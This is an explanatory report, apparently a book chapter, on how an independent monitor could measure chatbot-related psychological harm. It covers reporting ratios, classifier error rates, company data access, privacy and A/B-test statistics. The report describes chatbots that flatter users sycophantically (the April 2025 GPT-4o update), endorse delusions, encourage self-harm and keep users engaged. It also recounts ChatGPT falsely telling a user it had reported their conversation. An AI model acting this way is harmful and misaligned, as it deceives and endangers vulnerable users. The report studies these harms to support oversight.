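[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 100) / (30 / 200) = 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67

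A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions made up the same share of reports for product A as for the rest. In 2001 the researchers Evans, Waller and Davis suggested treating a result as a signal if it was based on at least three reports, the ratio was 2 or more, and a standard statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. Product A would easily meet all three conditions, so the staff should investigate it.

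Announcing that product A makes people delusional 2.67 times as often would be a mistake, because its users might report delusions less often than users of the other products, despite the high ratio. If product A had 100 million users and all the others together had 20 million, product A would have 0.4 reports of delusions per million users and the others would have 1.5.

Publicity can badly distort the ratio. Suppose a newspaper runs a long article about people who became delusional while using product A, and 60 more families recognise the description and report old cases. Delusions now make up 100 of product A's 160 reports, and the ratio rises to 4.17, though the product has not changed. If the article had instead been about lost sleep and had prompted 100 reports of it, delusions would have made up 40 of 200 reports. The ratio would have fallen to 1.33 and the signal would have disappeared,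 even though the 40 reports of delusions were still on file.

The usual remedy is to calculate the ratio from reports that arrived before the story broke. That will be difficult for chatbots, because the press was writing about AI delusions before any reporting scheme existed. News coverage would probably distort the ratio most for ChatGPT. Chung and colleagues found ChatGPT in 51 of their 71 news articles, compared with ten for Character.AI, although some of their searches included both names. Staff could also calculate a separate ratio for reports from clinicians, who also read the news but have examined the patient.

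### Incident databases

News stories also feed public databases of AI incidents, the two best known being the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Anyone can search them, but they may not show whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked in how many conversations each year a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user seeking support. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold.

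But many of the 77 entries were duplicates, and others were general stories about how chatbots handle talk of suicide. After removing both kinds, the researchers had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Those numbers are too small to show a trend and are certainly far below the true totals.

The number of harms per entry also varies widely. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the researchers estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the Danish study of 38 patients.

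The number of entries may rise because chatbots have become more harmful, but also because more people are using them, reporters have become interested, or a court case has produced 20 articles about one death. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated harm and use separately, using surveys, web traffic and figures that OpenAI had published from its logs. They estimated that bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total, but the share of conversations that were bad fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

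This approach is much better than counting articles, but its answer is uncertain. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's figures applied to every chatbot and that the share of users talking about suicide stayed constant. They calculated only a 59 percent chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. They also counted bad replies rather than injured people, so the number of deaths could have risen or fallen. A yearly total would also not reveal a brief rise in harm from a faulty update that the company withdrew after two weeks.

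The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. A monitor's staff should read the articles in them because even an article about one family can describe a pattern that no test designer had thought of. But they can't use these articles to determine how common the pattern is. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms, including these, are too private for people to report one by one, and that researchers will need surveys and data from the companies.

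## Access to conversations and usage data

A monitor can learn that a harm exists from users' and doctors' reports. But to work out how common it is, and whether a new model has made it worse, the monitor needs data that only the company has.

### What only the company holds

ChatGPT users can download their own conversations and give them to a researcher. OpenAI also knows how long each person spent chatting and at what hours, which version of the model replied, its software's estimate of the person's age, and whether its classifiers flagged anything. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "possible suicidal intent" and "no concern". Only OpenAI can count its users.

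These records are most useful in combination. To find out whether a new model was keeping teenagers up late, a monitor would need ages, times of use and model versions for the same accounts. Even willing users can't always supply this information. Moore and colleagues could not identify the models that nine of their 19 participants had used.

The amount of hidden data is growing. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations. The notes could show how often a crisis builds up over several chats, but OpenAI published only test scores for the feature.

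### Published estimates of users in distress

OpenAI released its main estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied them to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives the numbers of people in the last column.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
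|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users are counted in more than one row. OpenAI's staff produced the figures by writing detailed guides to recognizing each kind of conversation, asking outside clinicians to review the definitions, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. It gave no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the true share for psychosis and mania is nearer 0.03 percent or 0.2 percent.

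OpenAI's figures describe what people typed in a given week and are not diagnoses. They also don't show whether the same people appear every week. The number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could therefore be anywhere from about 560,000, if the group never changes, to 29 million, if it changes completely each week. OpenAI could easily narrow that range by counting accounts over a full year.

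OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI both defined what counted as a satisfactory reply and assessed the replies itself.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Neither that update nor the one in May gave new percentages for users in distress. If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania. The percentages may have changed, though, because OpenAI has since replaced the model.

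Anthropic has published a comparable measurement. Researchers at the company and the University of Toronto used software to analyse about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 0.076 percent of the conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048 percent, or about 720 conversations, the distortion seemed to have happened.

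Anthropic's 0.076 percent and OpenAI's 0.07 percent are similar only by coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. If 1,000 people each had 20 conversations in a week and only one of those conversations was bad, the rate would be 0.1 percent of people but 0.005 percent of conversations. Anthropic's category, a distorted view of reality, is also broader than OpenAI's, which is psychosis or mania.

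### Why rare cases are hard to count

In a footnote to its October estimates, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Such false positives matter a great deal for a monitor that relies on a company's classifiers.

Suppose that 700 of every million users, or 0.07 percent, actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier flags 90 percent of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9 percent of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented.

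Real cases flagged: 700 × 0.90 = 630

False alarms: 999,300 × 0.001 = 999

Share of flags that are real: 630 / (630 + 999) = 39%

The classifier flags 1,629 people, about six in ten of them wrongly, and misses 70 real cases. Simply counting the flags would give a rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true rate.

The result depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
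|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,993 | 10,623 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,629 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 730 | 86% |

A small change to the classifier can therefore look like a sharp rise in illness. If specificity fell from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, the number of flags would rise by 61 percent even if no more users were ill. A company that changed its classifier and its chatbot in the same week could not tell from the flags alone which change had caused the rise. A stricter classifier could also hide a real increase in illness.

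Small tests can't establish the accuracy a monitor would need. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on 100 invented therapy conversations written by clinicians. The classifier found every conversation in which the user hinted at self-harm and raised no false alarms in that category. But with so few conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its specificity reached down to 95 percent. At that level it would wrongly flag about 50,000 people in every million.

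Automated labeling also makes more mistakes on real chats. Moore and colleagues used an AI model to label the messages in their logs, then read every message it marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The people in those logs were in serious trouble, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary traffic.

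A monitor should ask for more than the number of flagged conversations. The company should say when it changes a classifier and run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks. Clinicians who work for the monitor should read a random sample of flagged conversations to see how many were flagged correctly.

Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, the 70 missed people are among 998,371 whom the classifier did not flag, so clinicians would have to check about 14,000 people to find one. Concentrating on conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold would be more efficient, with a smaller random sample of the rest in case the classifier misses some kinds of distress altogether.

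### The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for missed cases in 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot, and the other two were at Northwestern University and New York University.

The Ash chatbot can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The researchers had another AI model judge each conversation four times to find cases the classifier had missed.

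The AI judge flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own. In the other three, which concerned self-harm rather than suicide, the user received no crisis resources during that conversation.

One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting on it. The classifier did not flag the coded messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help. An outside tester would probably not think of a case like this.

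The researchers put the rate of missed cases at 3 in 800, or 0.38 percent. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, which lowers the rate. Without them, the rate would be 3 in 536, or 0.56 percent, if all 456 conversations that the classifier caught were real cases. Among the 80 cases that the classifier missed, the rate was nearly 4 percent.

The bigger uncertainty is in the other 19,200 conversations, which the AI judge did not flag and the psychologists did not read. The researchers rightly call their estimate a lower bound. They also raised the threshold for review partway through, from one flag in four attempts for the September 2025 conversations to three in four for December's. All three failures came from September, and the stricter rule may partly explain why December had none.

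Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, found the results reassuring, though he too noted that they were a lower bound (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). The results are fairly good evidence that Ash usually offers a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. They provide little evidence about delusions, which the audit did not cover, or about whether anyone called the line. Outsiders cannot check the work because the transcripts are too sensitive to publish. A monitor could repeat the audit with its own psychologists and have them read some of the unflagged conversations too.

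### What outsiders can learn without the company

One way researchers can work without a company's cooperation is to ask users for their chat logs. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations this way, but from only 19 people.

In those logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help 56 percent of the time. In about 10 percent of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

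The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. They could not compare their participants with people who had equally long and romantic conversations and came to no harm, so the study can't show which features of a conversation are dangerous. A company could make that comparison across millions of accounts.

Even one user's chat logs can reveal a failure that averages would hide. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full conversations of Allan Brooks, who spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

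Other researchers use simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had an AI model play characters who each had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a risky plan. The model played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

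A second AI model scored the replies. Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their replies generally became more worrying as the conversation went on. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies also improved for at least five turns.

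The researchers also asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the replies. The correlation between a clinician's score and the AI model's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. This is encouraging for automated scoring, but it also shows how much clinicians disagree about what counts as a worrying reply.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often problems occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than the apps people use, which may have memory and extra safeguards. The models were becoming out of date by the time the study came out in August 2026. It tested GPT-5, but ChatGPT's default model was already GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

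Researchers can use test accounts to study something closer to the real product. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude's app and website using accounts set up for fictional users aged 13 to 17, with the memory feature both on and off. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and did not give in when the testers pushed back.

Researchers who worked on the donated logs want lawmakers to go further and require companies to give outside auditors access to their models, according to Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*. That access would make tests like these easier to run.

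### Four levels of access

A company could give a monitor its data at several levels of detail. The more detail the monitor gets, the more it can find out, and the more harm a leak could do.

| Level | What the monitor gets | What it could find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate tables | Totals by month, age group and model version | Whether flags rose after a release | Can't check how the company counted |
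| Queries run inside the company | Results of analyses that the monitor chooses | Whether heavy night-time use comes before signs of mania | The company can withhold results |
| Secure research room | Individual conversations without names | How often the classifier is wrong | Rich detail can still identify people |
| Records linked to health data | Chat histories matched with hospital records | Whether users of one version had more admissions | Serious privacy risk; slow to set up |

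Companies already publish tables on other subjects. Anthropic, for example, reports twice a year on child abuse material and government requests for data. A similar report on psychological harm, with user counts, would cost little.

Anthropic has also run queries for outsiders, in a pilot called Anthropic Insights. The company analysed Claude conversations from April and May 2026 for several partners, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR wanted to compare how people used Claude's coding tool before and after a new model came out. Anthropic paid for the analyses and reviewed every result by hand before sharing it, partly to protect users' privacy.

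A monitor could use the same method to compare signs of distress before and after a release. But if the company reviews the results, it can withhold embarrassing ones by citing privacy. An independent privacy officer should review them instead, and the monitor should be free to publish a list of the queries the company refused, as Transluce can in its pilot with OpenAI.

In a secure research room, analysts work on computers they can't copy anything from, and staff check each table before releasing it. National statistics offices have long handled tax and census records this way. A university or public body could run the room so the company would not control access. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm through secure repositories, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

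Linked records would be the most informative. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that doctors at one large medical centre found 61 percent of their "AI psychosis" patients were in a first episode of psychosis. Linked records could also show how many people used the same chatbot and stayed well.

To link their records, the company and the health service could each convert names and dates of birth into codes, using the same secret key. A third organisation would match the codes and give analysts the combined records without the names. The company would not see anyone's health records, and the health service would not see the chats. But many people sign up with only an email address, so the matching would work poorly unless users volunteered more information.

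A monitor would also need hundreds of thousands of volunteers, or a law that allowed linkage without individual consent. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a panel of 10,000 users would include about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and people in that state may be the least likely to volunteer.

### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Some valued being able to talk without shame or judgement, and participants expected more privacy than the law guarantees. If users learned that a monitor might read their conversations, some would stop confiding, including a few who had nobody else to talk to.

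Giving a monitor access to conversations would be a serious loss of privacy, but the conversations are not fully private now. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A monitor would add a few more readers, and it could work under stricter rules than the company does.

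Those rules should first require the monitor to read as little as possible. It can answer most of its questions with totals alone, and it could withhold any total small enough to identify someone. When clinicians must read conversations, a random sample will usually be enough. The monitor should record who opened each conversation and delete its copies on a fixed date. It should also have legal protection against requests from police, insurers and employers, because removing a name does little to disguise someone who has described their divorce, job and town.

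Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A monitor looking for psychological harm can work without the model's code or training data, but it needs user numbers, release dates and details of how the classifiers work. Competitors might want to see these details, so the monitor's members can sign confidentiality agreements that protect them and still allow rates of harm to be published. The case for keeping the classifiers' exact rules secret is stronger, because some users would try to get around them.

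Fear of lawsuits may be the hardest obstacle. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the California mental health cases planned to file more lawsuits. If a company's analysis shows that a model is harming people, those lawyers can use it to argue that the company knew about the harm. A cautious legal department might advise against doing the analysis.

American hospitals had a similar problem with reports of medical errors. Under a 2005 federal law, they can send analyses of their mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court. The law doesn't protect the patient's original medical records. A law for chatbots could likewise protect the analyses a company prepares for the monitor, without removing families' right to obtain the conversations. Some plaintiffs would lose useful evidence, but without some protection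 companies might never produce much of that evidence.

### Researcher access in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a legal route to some companies' internal data. This route covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, which under the act include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

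Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data, and it can require that researchers use a secure research room. The company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the request. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

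The act's categories do not fit chatbots well. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and private chats with ChatGPT are not shared that way. ChatGPT's search feature looks more like a search engine, and in 2025 OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. But the access rules apply to OpenAI only to the extent that the Commission designates its service. If a designation covered only search, OpenAI could argue that it did not extend to a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT had not used search.

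Data on a chatbot is easier to access when the chatbot is part of a platform designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation under the act into X's use of Grok. Researchers might therefore find it easier to get data on Grok's conversations on X than on ChatGPT's, though many more people confide in ChatGPT.

Even full coverage would not allow continuous monitoring, because researchers get data for a particular project, after an application that can take months.

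## Comparing groups and setting thresholds for action

Even if a monitor had full access to OpenAI's records and found that 700 of every million ChatGPT users had shown signs of psychosis or mania in one week, it could not tell how many of them the chatbot had harmed, because some were already ill or would have fallen ill anyway. The monitor would also need a comparison group of similar people who used a different version of the chatbot or none.

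The best way to make two groups of users similar is to assign users to them at random. If a computer randomly picks a million users to get a new model and another million to keep the old one, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of lonely teenagers, recent divorcees and people with schizophrenia. If signs of mania then become clearly more common in the first group, the new model is the most likely explanation.

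### A/B tests and staged rollouts

AI companies already create such groups. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the small A/B tests the company runs before updating ChatGPT. Staff look at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and how much they use the chatbot.

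A staged rollout, in which some users get a new version before others, can serve the same purpose if the company picks the first users at random. If it starts with paying subscribers or volunteers, any difference between the groups may come from the people rather than the model. Volunteers can still be good at spotting odd behaviour in the model.

Even a fair comparison of two versions of a chatbot shows only which is worse. If both make one user in 10,000 delusional, the two groups of users will look the same.

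### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had two comparable groups of users when it tested a notorious update to GPT-4o, but still released it. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it began training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

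OpenAI engineers narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, according to a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A version that staff called HH did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

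OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh a few colleagues' unease against good test scores and happy users, and it gave more weight to the scores.

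OpenAI released HH over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That seems right, but a more basic gap in the A/B test was that nobody was measuring whether either group was coming to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

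The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. It returned users to GG, a version from late March, and Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, the control group was already using a sycophantic model. Even a good measure of harm would then have shown only how much worse HH was than GG. A monitor should therefore also compare new models with an older one that has a better record, if the company can still run it.

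OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when the A/B results look good. But it still has a strong interest in how often people return. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

A count of daily users does not distinguish people who return to ChatGPT because it is useful from people who return because they can't stop. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies could end up selecting models that retain users instead of helping them. The post says this had probably not shaped models much so far, since each test gives only a yes or no about one update.

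### Randomised studies of chatbot use

Some longer trials do measure well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran jointly. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Everyone was supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

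Participants who chose to chat for longer were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of both. However, loneliness may have led them to chat for longer.

The differences between the assigned groups were small and depended on the analysis. When the researchers held time spent constant, people who used a voice version were slightly less lonely than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. That adjustment is risky because the voice versions led people to chat for longer, so the researchers were no longer comparing quite the same groups that random assignment had created.

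The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Based on the trial, OpenAI's safety researchers proposed suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the proposal made no progress for months. Their criticism of the design had some merit, but a break reminder is easy to add, so a company can reasonably ask for less proof before adding one than before withdrawing a model.

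In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. This is only mildly reassuring, because a trial of that size would usually miss effects as small as those larger trials have since found.

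One of those larger trials helps explain how an A/B test can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the inner workings of an AI model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

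In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People using the warm versions also reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Four weeks of chatting brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A company that tested these versions for only a day would have seen mostly their initial appeal.

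In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people.

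The effect is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory. But in a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Most of them therefore preferred the version that, in the longer trial, left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access with a browser extension. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores typically differ). The difference remained two weeks after the ban ended. Some participants said they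 had asked friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT.

This is fairly good evidence that heavy reliance on chatbots can displace some human contact, but the participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The 14-day group was also more likely to complete the final survey (86 percent, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group), perhaps because participants received $80 for the longer ban and less than $6 for the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for the dropouts. They found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

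These trials are far too small to provide much evidence about psychosis or suicide. If OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07 percent applied to the British trial, one or two of its 2,028 participants would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. An A/B test can include millions of people, more than any university could afford to recruit.

### How stopping boundaries work

A company can check an A/B test every morning, and a monitor might want to do the same. Frequent checks catch harm sooner but produce more false alarms, which a stopping boundary limits.

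Statisticians often express the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance. If two versions of a chatbot are equally safe, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so a single test at the usual 5 percent level uses 1.96 as its threshold.

Suppose the monitor checks the data five times, at equal intervals, and raises the alarm the first time z passes 1.96 in either direction. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14 percent. Five unrelated tests would give 23 percent, but each check here includes the data from earlier ones. With ten checks, the chance rises to 19 percent, according to simulations in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

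The remedy is to raise the threshold. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and comes down as data accumulate. For five looks, their threshold at look number k is:

z = 2.04 × √(5 / k)

Both methods keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

| Look | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Pocock threshold |
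|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

The O'Brien-Fleming threshold starts high because early results fluctuate. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference by an ordinary test. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that the difference was no longer significant.

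The extra caution requires few additional users. In simulated A/B tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early look with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries raised the maximum number of users needed by less than 4 percent. A later method, called alpha spending, lets a board use part of the 5 percent false-positive risk at each look, even if the looks aren't evenly spaced or scheduled in advance.

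A monitor's harder choice is how much proof of harm to require. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries suit a drug company that wants to be sure of a benefit before ending a trial early. They can be too slow to flag a suspected harm, for which FDA expects boards to require less proof. If z reached 3 at the first weekly look, a monitor using O'Brien-Fleming would wait at least another week, while one using Pocock's threshold would raise an alarm immediately.

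A false alarm during a staged rollout also does relatively little harm, because the company just keeps most people on the old model for another week or two while somebody investigates. A monitor could therefore reasonably accept a 10 percent chance of a false alarm at this stage and ask for stronger evidence before recommending withdrawal of a model that everyone already uses.

Stopping a test early tends to make the harm look worse than it is, because a result is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has inflated it. In the textbook's simulations of trials with ten looks at the data, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that crossed the boundary was 0.53. The monitor may be right to stop the rollout even if its estimate of the harm is wrong, so it should be careful about the figure it publishes.

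### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a new model to a million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the old one. Its software flags 700 people in the old group for signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent. It flags 840 people in the new group, which is 20 percent more. With groups of equal size and fairly rare events, the calculation is simple:

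z = (840 − 700) / √(840 + 700) = 140 / 39.2 = 3.6

If this were the first of five looks, the result would fall short of the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 4.56. At the second look it would pass the threshold of 3.23. By Pocock's rule it would count as a signal straight away. (The software makes mistakes, but as long as it treats both groups alike, its mistakes will blur a real difference more often than they create a false one.)

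Now take something much rarer and more serious, such as a death by suicide, and suppose that it happens to 1 in 100,000 users during the test. If the new model raised that rate by 20 percent, the company could expect 10 deaths in the old group and 12 in the new one:

z = (12 − 10) / √(12 + 10) = 2 / 4.7 = 0.4

Nobody could tell this from luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the company would need many more users. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number needed in each group for a single test at the 5 percent level is:

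n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × 0.000022 / 0.000002² = 43 million

| Outcome | Old model, per million | New model, per million | z with a million per group | Users per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rise by 20% | 700 | 840 | 3.6 | 0.6 million |
| Rare deaths rise by 20% | 10 | 12 | 0.4 | 43 million |
| Rare deaths double | 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.4 million |

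OpenAI could find 86 million users for such a test, about a tenth of the people who use ChatGPT each week. But if the new model were worse, about 86 more people would die in its group than in the other before the test ended. The company would also have to find out who had died, which it can't do from its own records. Smaller companies could not run a test of this size.

Small A/B tests cannot reliably detect even a rise in flags. OpenAI has not said how many people tried HH. With 50,000 people in each group, a 20 percent rise would mean 42 flags instead of 35, for a z-score of only 0.8. Scoring HH's replies for sycophancy would have found the fault with much less effort, before any user saw it.

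### Frequent proxies and rare outcomes

A monitor would therefore have to rely mostly on proxies, more frequent events that it hopes will rise and fall with the serious harm. These could include flagged conversations, chats that run past 3 a.m., and chatbot replies that endorse a delusion.

Proxies can mislead badly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial used extra heartbeats as a proxy for the risk of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but more patients died on them than on placebo. Flags in chatbot conversations could mislead in a similar way. If a new model made people feel safe enough to mention suicidal thoughts, flags would rise even if more of those people then got help. A colder model might reduce flags because people in despair had stopped confiding in it.

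The monitor should check its proxies against actual outcomes. It could ask a sample of flagged users for consent to see their medical records, then check whether those with more flags were more likely to be hospitalized. It should also agree with the company in advance on a few main proxies, so that neither can pick the most convenient one afterwards.

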